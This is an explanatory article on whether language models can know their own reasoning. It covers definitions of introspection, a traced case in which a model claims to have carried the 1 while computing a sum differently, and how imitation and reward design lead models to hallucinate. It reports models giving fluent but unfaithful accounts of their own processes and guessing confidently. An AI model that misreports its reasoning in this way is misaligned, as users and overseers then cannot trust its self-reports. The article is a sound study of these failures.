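# Self-knowledge in language models: post-training and the limits of imitating human labels

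## What it would mean for a language model to know its own reasoning

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If a user asks one how it reached an answer, it will usually give a fluent account. This account is a self-report, meaning a statement a model makes about its own knowledge, behaviour, reasoning or internal states. It does not necessarily describe the computation inside the network that led to the answer. Its wording may instead come from explanations people have written of how they solved similar problems.

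In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the revision step included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the whole description is most likely a fabrication that mimics human writers, though they allow that some of it loosely corresponds to what happened in the model. For instance, the description included choosing rhyming couplets, and the rhyme of the first two lines did help cause the rhymes that followed.

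An explanation is plausible if a reader would accept that the model could have reached its answer that way. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer. The remark about rhyme may be partly faithful and the remark about reading aloud is not, but a reader couldn't tell this from their style.

### Whose words the model learns to produce

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in a large collection of text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network to make the token that came next more probable. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The target xₜ comes from whoever wrote the text, usually a person and sometimes another model. If the text is a schoolteacher's account of how she adds two numbers, the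 network is trained to predict her account, and no term in the formula describes how the network would add them. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that such data contain many demonstrations of introspection, and that a model can learn from them to act like an introspective agent whether or not it is one.

Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Developers often start post-training by fine-tuning the model on human-written examples. They collect prompts with good replies and continue the same kind of training on this smaller set. The model is still learning to predict text that people wrote, so any explanation in a reply describes how a person would reach the answer, or how a person imagines a machine would.

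In reinforcement learning from ratings, the model generates several replies to a prompt, people or a second model trained to predict their scores rate the replies, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The model now writes the replies itself, but the standard for judging them still comes from people. Raters see the text but not the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer, so they can reward an explanation for being clear or convincing but have hardly any way to reward it for being faithful to that computation.

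Reinforcement learning from checkable results replaces the human rater with a test, such as comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer or checking that its program runs correctly. No person supplies or judges the wording of the model's reasoning, and training makes whatever text tends to precede right answers more probable. The model's explanations therefore depend less on human ones, but this training does not by itself make them accurate accounts of the model's own computation, because the test checks only the answer.

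These stages don't usually use facts about the model itself as training targets. Developers could create such targets by measuring a model and training it on the measurements, rather than by asking people to write better explanations.

### Four things a model might know about itself

"Knowing its own reasoning" covers several abilities, and an experimenter has to check each of them differently.

- **Whether it knows an answer.** *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of cognitive tests for language models, puts a question to a model and then, in a separate turn, asks for a yes or no on whether the model could answer it correctly. A "yes" counts as accurate if the answer was right, a "no" if it was wrong.
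- **How it would behave.** The model predicts some property of its reply to a hypothetical prompt, and the experimenter runs the prompt to see.
- **What influenced a choice.** Here looking at the output is not enough. The experimenter must vary the suspected factor and see whether the choice changes.
- **What its activations hold at this moment.** To check a report of this kind, someone has to read the activations or set them.

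Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. A model could learn that it does badly at long multiplication without any access to how it multiplies. The earliest good results concern whether a model knows an answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which larger models were well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence in their answers matched how often they were right. Even people are unreliable when they report what influenced a choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

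### Inside one pass, and on the page

The word "reasoning" also has two meanings. It can mean the computation that produces each token, or the intermediate steps that many models now write out before they answer. To produce one token, the network passes the text so far through its layers once and computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software draws one token and adds it to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. In the experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the model answers with a single token when reasoning is off and first generates many tokens of reasoning when it is on.

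By the time the model answers, this written reasoning is part of its input. The model can reread it and summarise it correctly, but so can anyone else who has the text. Comșa and Shanahan note that any model could be given another model's conversation history and would carry on as if it had taken part. The computation within a forward pass, by contrast, may affect the output tokens without being recoverable from them. Later passes can also use activations computed at earlier positions, so a later report could draw on an earlier inner state. Experiments have to test whether a given report does.

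A correct summary of the written steps therefore leaves open whether those steps were faithful in the first place.

### Rival definitions of introspection

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the wider field, found little consensus on how to define or measure such abilities. Four definitions of introspection have shaped the experiments.

Under the definition in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails this test, since the name is likely to be in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could be introspective if M1 received no corrections on such problems, but if it received many, M2 could draw the same conclusion from the training data.

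Comșa and Shanahan use a less demanding, "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links the state to the report. They do not require the direct access that many philosophers consider the mark of human introspection. Their definition fits another philosophical tradition, which holds that people infer their own mental states much as they infer other people's.

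*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that a correct answer with a causal link to an internal state is not necessarily introspection. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, shows him the reading when he wakes, and asks whether he has a fever. His answer is correct and causally linked to the state of his body, but he has not introspected. The paper's definition requires privileged access, meaning that the process must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The motive is practical, since asking the model gains nothing if an outside evaluator can get the same information from the same text with the same amount of computation.

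Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions:

1. *Accuracy*: the description must be true.
2. *Grounding*: it must depend causally on the state described, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer because training taught it to do so is accurate and ungrounded.
3. *Internality*: the influence must not run through the model's own earlier output.
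4. *Metacognitive representation*: the network must represent the state as a state of its own before it puts it into words. Suppose that an experimenter stimulates a network towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" simply because that word is now the most probable, without having registered anything about itself.

Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth criterion, which Singh and colleagues think poses the hardest problem. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passed a threshold would be accurate, causal and internal without monitoring anything. They conclude that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense.

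Most practical purposes may not require self-knowledge in that strong sense. For a user to learn something from a model's explanation, the explanation must be accurate because of the state it describes, not because the model inferred it from text or from general knowledge about language models. This requirement is stricter than the lightweight definition, but we can apply it without deciding what would count as a representation of one's own state.

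### The sampling-temperature dispute

One small experiment shows how much depends on the choice of definition. Sampling temperature is a setting, T, that controls how random a model's output is. If the network gives token i the score zᵢ, the software draws that token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one comes up about 88% of the time at temperature T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. The software applies this setting after the model's last layer, so the temperature affects only which tokens come out.

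Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature because it has no direct human analogue, so a model cannot report it by copying what people write about their inner lives. When they simply told Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered HIGH. The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its report. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, but say they did not measure how often the model is right.

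Song and colleagues measured this on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, largely regardless of the real setting. The researchers then gave each model sentences generated at clearly low or clearly high temperatures and asked it to judge the temperature. Models did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences, and accuracy was never above chance.

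*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature. The accuracies show only that the outside model and the generator were equally unable to infer it. The generator could in principle have compared each word with its own probabilities and noticed a run of unlikely choices, which the outside model could not do. There was no sign that any of the four did so, although a single short sentence gives a model little evidence of the temperature.

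Suppose a model did get its temperature right by this method. It would have introspected under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but not under Song and colleagues' if another model could read the sentence just as well. It would fail Lindsey's internality condition however accurate it was, because the temperature's influence on its answer runs through sampled text. It is unclear whether the model would meet Binder and colleagues' definition. The temperature setting is not in any model's training data, which counts in favour, but an M2 that also saw the sentence would be as well placed as M1 to infer it.

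*Missing the Subject*, a philosophical critique by Zakharova, compares the model with a person who rereads her own paragraph and concludes from its disorder that she must have been anxious. The person may be right, but a stranger could draw the same conclusion. I think a model's report of this kind likewise adds nothing for readers who already have the transcript.

### Two controls

Two checks recur in experiments on self-report. The first compares the model with an outside observer, which for Binder and colleagues is a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. The choice of observer matters a great deal, because a model may predict itself better than the observer does only because the two models are dissimilar. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), three of the researchers behind the temperature test, had already raised this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge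 of Language*. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They correlated each model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities that it, and every other model, assigned to the sentences or words. Similar models predicted each other well, and a model predicted itself no better than similarity alone would explain.

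Singh and colleagues re-examined a task in which models predict labels computed from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that, across nine tests of behaviour, a model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its conduct as well as its answers about itself did. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

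The other check is to change the model's internal state and see whether its report changes accordingly. Binder and colleagues do this by altering a model's behaviour with further training. Lindsey uses concept injection, which adds a pattern representing a known concept to the model's activations. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the experimenters keep the visible text fixed and either disturb the activations at one position or leave them alone. The model must report the position, or "none" if nothing was disturbed. This kind of check matters most after a model has been trained on self-reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that plain fine-tuning produced reports that did not depend on the state they were supposed to describe, and that intervening on the state during training could fix this.

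Neither check is enough alone. In Comșa and Shanahan's examples, changing the temperature did change the model's report, but a comparison with an outside reader of the same sentence is needed to show that the change came through the text. A model that outperforms every available observer may do so only because none of them is similar enough to it.

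## How a model says it added 36 and 59, and what it did

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small model from October 2024, to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. They then asked it to explain briefly how it got that, and it described the method that schools teach: it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers reconstructed the computation that produced the 95, they found no carrying step.

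### Two pathways

In their reconstruction, the network worked on the sum in two ways at once. One pathway estimated its rough size, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other pathway dealt only with the last digit. Since one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results gave 95. If "near 92" means between 87 and 97, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95.

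The school method needs a carry because it adds the tens separately from the ones. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to 8, and the 1 carried from the ones makes 9. The rough-size pathway estimates the sum of 36 and 59 as whole quantities, so it doesn't need a carry.

The model's explanation was partly right. Lindsey and colleagues note that, like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, and it did use the entry for 6 and 9.

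### How the researchers traced and tested the pathways

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret directly. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the output of the network's neurons using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many stand for something a person can recognise. To find out what the arithmetic features stood for, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for "6 plus 9" as a regular grid of points.

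For one prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers reversed the activity of one group of features at a time in the original network and watched what changed. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. When they instead suppressed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the last-digit pathway did not change. This independence is the best evidence that there are two pathways. Suppressing the final 9, however, gave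 91, although by the same logic 6 plus 6 should have given 92.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model predicted 1998 instead.

They also traced the conversation in which the model explained itself, and found the same features contributing to the 95. This rules out the possibility that the model carries the 1 when a person asks but adds differently when given only the sum. However, the graph they describe ends at the 95, so it does not cover the passes that produced the explanation.

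*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that when an explanation leaves out a cause, the forward passes that produced the explanation may never have drawn on that cause, or may have drawn on it without naming it. More transcripts cannot show which happened. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation was wrong about the method, but that alone does not show that the model lacked access to information about the method when it wrote the explanation.

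### What the tracing may have missed

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, and the differences appear in the graph as error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also does not explain the network's attention patterns, which determine what it draws from earlier tokens. The interventions show that the two pathways matter, but they can't rule out a weak carry signal in the parts of the computation that the graph leaves unexplained.

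Other models may also add differently. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trains small classifiers to read the carry from a model's activations, and treats a digit that comes out one too low as a sign that the model lost a carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for separate digit positions, and argues that models do more than combine rules of thumb. "I carried the 1" might be closer to the truth for a model that works digit by digit, but the wording alone wouldn't show which method the model used.

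### The argument from imitation

Why did the model describe carrying at all? Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learns to explain maths by simulating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do maths "in its head" without such help. We can set this out as an argument:

1. A model learns to explain its answers from text that people wrote.
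2. This text describes human methods.
3. Optimisation produced the network's own methods, and the text does not describe them.
4. So the explanation that best fits the training data is the human one, whether or not it is true of the model.

The training formula shows how the conclusion follows. Suppose that, among writers who explain a sum like this one, a fraction q(e) give explanation e, and that the model assigns it probability p(e). The average loss is

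−Σₑ q(e) log p(e),

which is lowest when p(e) = q(e) for every explanation. If 90% of writers say that they carried the 1, the best predictor gives that explanation a probability of 90%, even if the network never carries anything. An accurate description of the two pathways, which hardly any writer would give, would increase the loss. So where human and model methods differ, imitation actively penalises an accurate report.

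People wrote most of the training text, and the models that wrote the rest had learned from people how to explain themselves. The text describes human methods, but people have several ways to add. Someone might add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, for example. The argument therefore predicts that the model will give an explanation some person would give, and the wording of the question may affect which one.

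We can safely assume that Claude 3.5 Haiku's training text didn't describe the network's methods, because the researchers published their description after Anthropic had trained the model. The assumption is less safe for later models, whose training data may include articles about the two pathways. A later model that described a size estimate and a last-digit lookup could be repeating what it had read about a different network. Such a report would fail Lindsey's grounding condition even if it were true. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests the more direct remedy of training a model to describe its own internal workings.

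The premises show that imitation does not reward accurate self-description, but the network may still have access to its own states. The formula determines which probabilities are best, not how the network computes them.

An imitated explanation may be true, for instance if the model and the person use the same method. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A person would explain the answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The same explanation from the model would have been right but incomplete, because the model also used a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

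In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the researchers found that the model had prepared candidate rhyme words before it began the line. A poet's usual explanation, "I chose the rhyme first", would be true of those poems. For the rest, the explanation might be false, or the tools might have missed the plan. The model could give the same explanation for every poem without any access to how it wrote them.

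A network might also learn to use its own states because they help it predict what people write. If a writer's next words depend on whether she recognizes a name, the network's own familiarity with the name may be a good guide to what she will write, and a report based on that signal would depend on a real internal state. But this works only where the network resembles the writer. The network adds 36 and 59 differently from the writer, so using its own method would make it worse at predicting her explanation.

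### Whether any stage of training rewards introspection

Some sceptics extend the argument to all of standard training. In pretraining, the network predicts other authors' text, so modelling people well helps it more than modelling itself well. Reinforcement learning from ratings rewards the model for producing what users like. A sense of its own uncertainty might help it avoid false statements, but that requires much less than a general ability to introspect. Reinforcement learning from checkable results looks more promising, since the model works from its own output and might benefit from tracking whether its approach is succeeding. But it can judge this by rereading what it has written, just as it could judge someone else's work.

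The sceptics have two further doubts. Even if training rewarded one kind of introspection, it might produce a mechanism for that kind alone. And a network with access to its own states might not use that access when it writes "I", because in most of the text it learned from, "I" refers to somebody else. When it predicts the next post in a forum thread, for example, its own states are relevant only to the extent that they resemble the poster's.

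One reply is that if the network's processes were similar enough to human ones, the easiest way to imitate people's descriptions of their own thinking might be to consult its own states. Even on this view, where the processes differ, imitation favours an account that hides the difference. It is also unclear whether training on long problems, where a model must notice that it is confused and start again, would teach it to detect its own confusion or only to judge when a person would be confused.

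Others compare the model to a small child, who also starts with only other people's descriptions of feelings and has to connect them with his own. A model that trains on its own output might do the same. But a child learns the word "angry" from people who have the same kind of anger, and he can connect it with his own hot face and clenched fists. A network's states need not correspond to the human feelings that the words describe.

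An experimenter planted a concept in models' activations for one of five sentences and reports that larger models were better at saying which sentence it was. If the result holds up, models can have this sort of ability without anyone deliberately training it.

The addition case is a reason to be cautious about arguments based on what training rewards. No stage of training directly rewarded having one pathway that estimates the sum's rough size and another that looks up its last digit. The pathways developed because they helped the network predict the right digits. Introspection could develop in the same way if it helped with something that training does reward. The sceptics give good reasons to expect introspection to be rare and uneven, but an experiment could overturn that expectation.

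### The comparison with people

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed the psychological evidence on self-explanation and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order cognitive processes. Subjects were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced their response, or unaware of its influence. They argued that people explain a response by using theories they already hold to judge what would plausibly have caused it. They also quoted the psychologist Mandler's view that, for many mental processes, only the products reach consciousness.

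Other psychologists disputed this. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review was selective and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also criticises Nisbett and Wilson for treating similarity between observers' and subjects' explanations as evidence that the subjects had no access to their own processes. The explanations could also match because the observers had correctly guessed what the subjects knew. In a separate reanalysis of one study by Nisbett and a colleague, a critic found clear evidence of access and proposed asking under what conditions people have it.

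The addition case avoids the problem with observers because the researchers had independent evidence about how Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95. Anyone asked to guess the method would probably have said that the model carried the 1, which is also what the model wrote, but the evidence did not support that answer.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. A person who says she carried the 1 has often just done so, step by step, and can remember the 15. These intermediate results are products in Mandler's sense, and she may report them correctly without knowing how her brain retrieved them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had written no intermediate steps that it could look back on. When people rely on theories to explain their own thinking, those theories are about people, whereas the model's explanation applies a theory about people to a different kind of system. Nisbett and Wilson's thesis also concerns what people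 can access. The argument from imitation concerns what training rewards, so it would still apply to a network with perfect access to its own states.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends the models by comparing them with people. It argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want a justification, which neither people nor models produce by tracing their own mechanism. Carrying the 1 is a good justification for 95, since anyone can check it. But the researchers asked how the model got the answer, and it replied in the past tense with a list of steps it had supposedly taken. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether 95 is correct, but it would mislead someone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong, because the model used a different method.

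### Self-descriptions written by developers

In fine-tuning, developers can train a model on text about itself, such as a reply in which an assistant says that it has no feelings. Unless somebody has measured the model first, the argument from imitation still applies, because the reply reflects what a person believes about the model or wants it to say. It is a human label, like the schoolteacher's account of addition. Training on such a reply makes it more probable whatever the model's internal states are, and the same is true of replies that claim feelings.

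In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) looked for the effects of such training in 115 models from more than 25 providers, with about 40 conversations per model. In each three-turn conversation, the model named a creative-writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, wrote a response to it, then described and rated the quality of its thinking during the task. Across 4,595 conversations, models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first turns and denied having experiences in 18.0% of final turns.

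Denial rates differed greatly between providers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave denials in 82–95% of conversations in both turns, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 5% in the first turn to 85% in the last. DeTure takes the clustering as a sign that denial is a policy of the company that trains the model. This is more plausible than inner lives happening to vary by company, but the evidence is indirect, because DeTure did not compare versions of a model with and without the training in question, and a provider's models may share much else.

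The answers also varied with the preceding text. Among models that had not denied having preferences, 9.8% of conversations ended in a denial when the chosen prompt was about consciousness, compared with 16.2% when it was not. DeTure does not settle the causal direction, because the same training could affect both the choice of prompt and the later answer.

DeTure goes further and calls the denials a trained misrepresentation, because models that disclaim preferences still choose prompts, often about thresholds, archives and erasure. The study cannot establish this, partly because other language models labelled the replies and could give one that treated the question as uncertain the same label as a flat denial. DeTure also acknowledges that there is no ground truth, so the benchmark measures whether a model's statements are consistent with one another, not whether they are accurate. A model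 trained on human fiction could choose such themes without having any preference, and a model that readily describes its enjoyment may be imitating people who enjoy writing. So the Llama models' low rate of denial is not evidence that they describe themselves more accurately than the Qwen models.

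## Human answers to questions the model cannot answer

Fine-tuning on replies that are not about the model can also distort its self-reports. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave the example of a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The person writing the reply knows the answer, *Solo*. The example trains the model to state a fact it has if it learned the title in pretraining, and to guess the title if it didn't. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman concluded that correct answers of this kind teach a model to hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. Training on wrong answers can instead teach the model to withhold information it has.

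The writer can't avoid this by being more careful, because she usually doesn't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's output, since ChatGPT has learned more facts than the small model.

An earlier version of the argument concerns when to request information. A person with good common sense rarely needs to look up everyday facts. A model that copies her will request information just as rarely, and when it lacks a fact she would have relied on, it will guess and act as if it had checked. Nothing in its behaviour shows that it guessed. If the model has more knowledge than the person, it will instead collect information it doesn't need. The problem can arise even when the two have the same facts and differ only in skill. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use a calculator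 too rarely.

### Why imitation averages over hidden knowledge

The formal reason comes from research on agents in simulated environments. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, considered a teacher who sees the full state S of an environment and a student who sees only part of it, o = f(S). The student learns by minimising its prediction loss on the teacher's actions, as a language model does on text. If the student can represent any policy that depends only on o, the best one is

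π(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | S) | f(S) = o].

The student gives each action the teacher's average probability for it across all the states that look the same to the student. The appendix to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proves this by grouping those states together. The student has to use the same probabilities for every state in a group, and its loss is lowest when they equal the teacher's average.

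A student that imitates a better-informed teacher can do much worse than it could without one. In one example there are four doors, three of them unlocked. One of the unlocked doors, picked at random, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two each have a penalty of 2. The fourth door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the student could find by trial and error. The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to open an unlocked door at random, for an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3. It doesn't learn to try the fourth door, because the teacher never uses it.

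"I don't know" resembles the fourth door because it is a safe choice that a knowledgeable teacher seldom has to make. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) similarly argues that experts who already have the information never demonstrate how to explore for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a labeller writes replies to 1,000 questions. She knows the answers to 900 and writes "I don't know" for the other 100. The model knows 600 of the answers. Suppose too that her knowledge is independent of the model's, and that nothing in a question shows whether she knows the answer. The best prediction is then that she will write "I don't know" 10% of the time, whatever the question. On 1,000 new questions of the same kind, a model that has learned this will reply as follows:

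| | Model knows the answer (600) | Model does not know (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | 540 | 360 |
| Says "I don't know" | 60 | 40 |

The model gives answers to 360 of the 400 questions it cannot answer correctly and says "I don't know" to 60 that it can. It says "I don't know" at the same rate in both groups, so a user cannot tell from the phrase whether the model knows the answer.

It is unrealistic to assume that the labeller's gaps are independent of the model's, because obscure questions are hard for both. In the most favourable case, the 100 questions the labeller cannot answer are all among the 400 the model cannot answer, and the model says "I don't know" only to those 100. It still attempts the other 300, because matching her 10% rate means abstaining only 100 times.

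Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran an experiment much like this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They first asked the pretrained model each of a set of trivia questions, sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. The more it got wrong, the more unfamiliar they considered the question. They then fine-tuned the model in three ways:

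- **Correct answers throughout.** The model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions.** The model said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar.
- **The same number of "I don't know" replies, assigned at random.** The model's replies did not vary with familiarity, as in the worked example.

Kang and colleagues explain the results as blind guessing. A network that cannot learn the right reply to each unfamiliar training example can still lower its average loss by learning how often each reply occurs among those examples. It then uses those frequencies when a new question is unfamiliar. In a multiple-choice version, they made the answers to unfamiliar training questions always B or C, and the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between the two.

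Imitation can teach a model to admit ignorance if the "I don't know" labels match the questions that the model itself can't answer. Someone has to test the model first to produce such labels. Schulman said that fine-tuning should ideally be based on what the network knows.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

In Schulman's view, imitation can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but reinforcement learning has to teach it when. A simple reward shows why this could work. Give the model 1 for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

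p − c(1 − p),

which is greater than 0 only when p > c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns (c = 1), answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it costs three times as much (c = 3), the threshold is 75%.

An ordinary correctness reward gives nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" (c = 0), so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more generally that language models' training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

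If the model is nearly always right on its 600 of the 1,000 questions and nearly always wrong on the other 400, its best policy with c = 1 or c = 3 is to answer the 600 and abstain on the 400. The labeller's knowledge no longer matters, as long as the answer key is right. The model doesn't have to calculate anything, because training makes abstaining more probable wherever its answers tend to lose reward.

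Kang and colleagues tried this with rewards of 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Dividing by 2 gives c = 1.5 and a threshold of 60%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should abstain on questions it knows nothing about, and it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed instead.

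Longer replies are harder to score because most of them mix true and false statements. Schulman pointed out that the reward models OpenAI then used predicted which of two replies a person would prefer, but not how much better or more accurate the preferred reply was. Raters could also lack the information needed to check a claim.

A reward model can have gaps in its knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained one on text from GPT-3.5, and it greatly overrated unfamiliar material. They trained another on text from the same pretrained model that the reward model was built on. The unfamiliar examples in that text were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar material low scores. Language models trained with this second reward model wrote biographies and plot summaries with far fewer false claims and about as many true ones. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, one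 such model wrote only that it is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine, whereas the model fine-tuned on human text added a town, character names and a cast.

### Signals inside the network

Such training can carry over to new questions only if the network contains some signal that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Kadavath and colleagues prompted models to output "true" or "false" and used the probabilities of those words to measure confidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kang and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as evidence that models' predictions are moderately calibrated.

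Lindsey and colleagues traced part of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted the model for the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. When the model continued a sentence about him, it wrote that he plays pickleball. When it replied as the assistant, it apologised and declined to answer. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when the model replies to a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball".

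To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The researchers therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

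The researchers also found a case where this mechanism fails. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. In this case, the features seem to have responded to a familiar name rather than to knowledge of a paper by Karpathy.

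Models can also act on graded confidence without being told to. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open Google model, tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, it behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. When the researchers told the model which threshold to use, it gave its confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

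### Training a model to state its confidence

A number is more useful than a choice between answering and abstaining, because users can then apply their own thresholds. Damani and colleagues trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out at

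p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty on miscalibration lacks this second property, because a model could get a higher expected reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, than by giving one with an even chance of being right.

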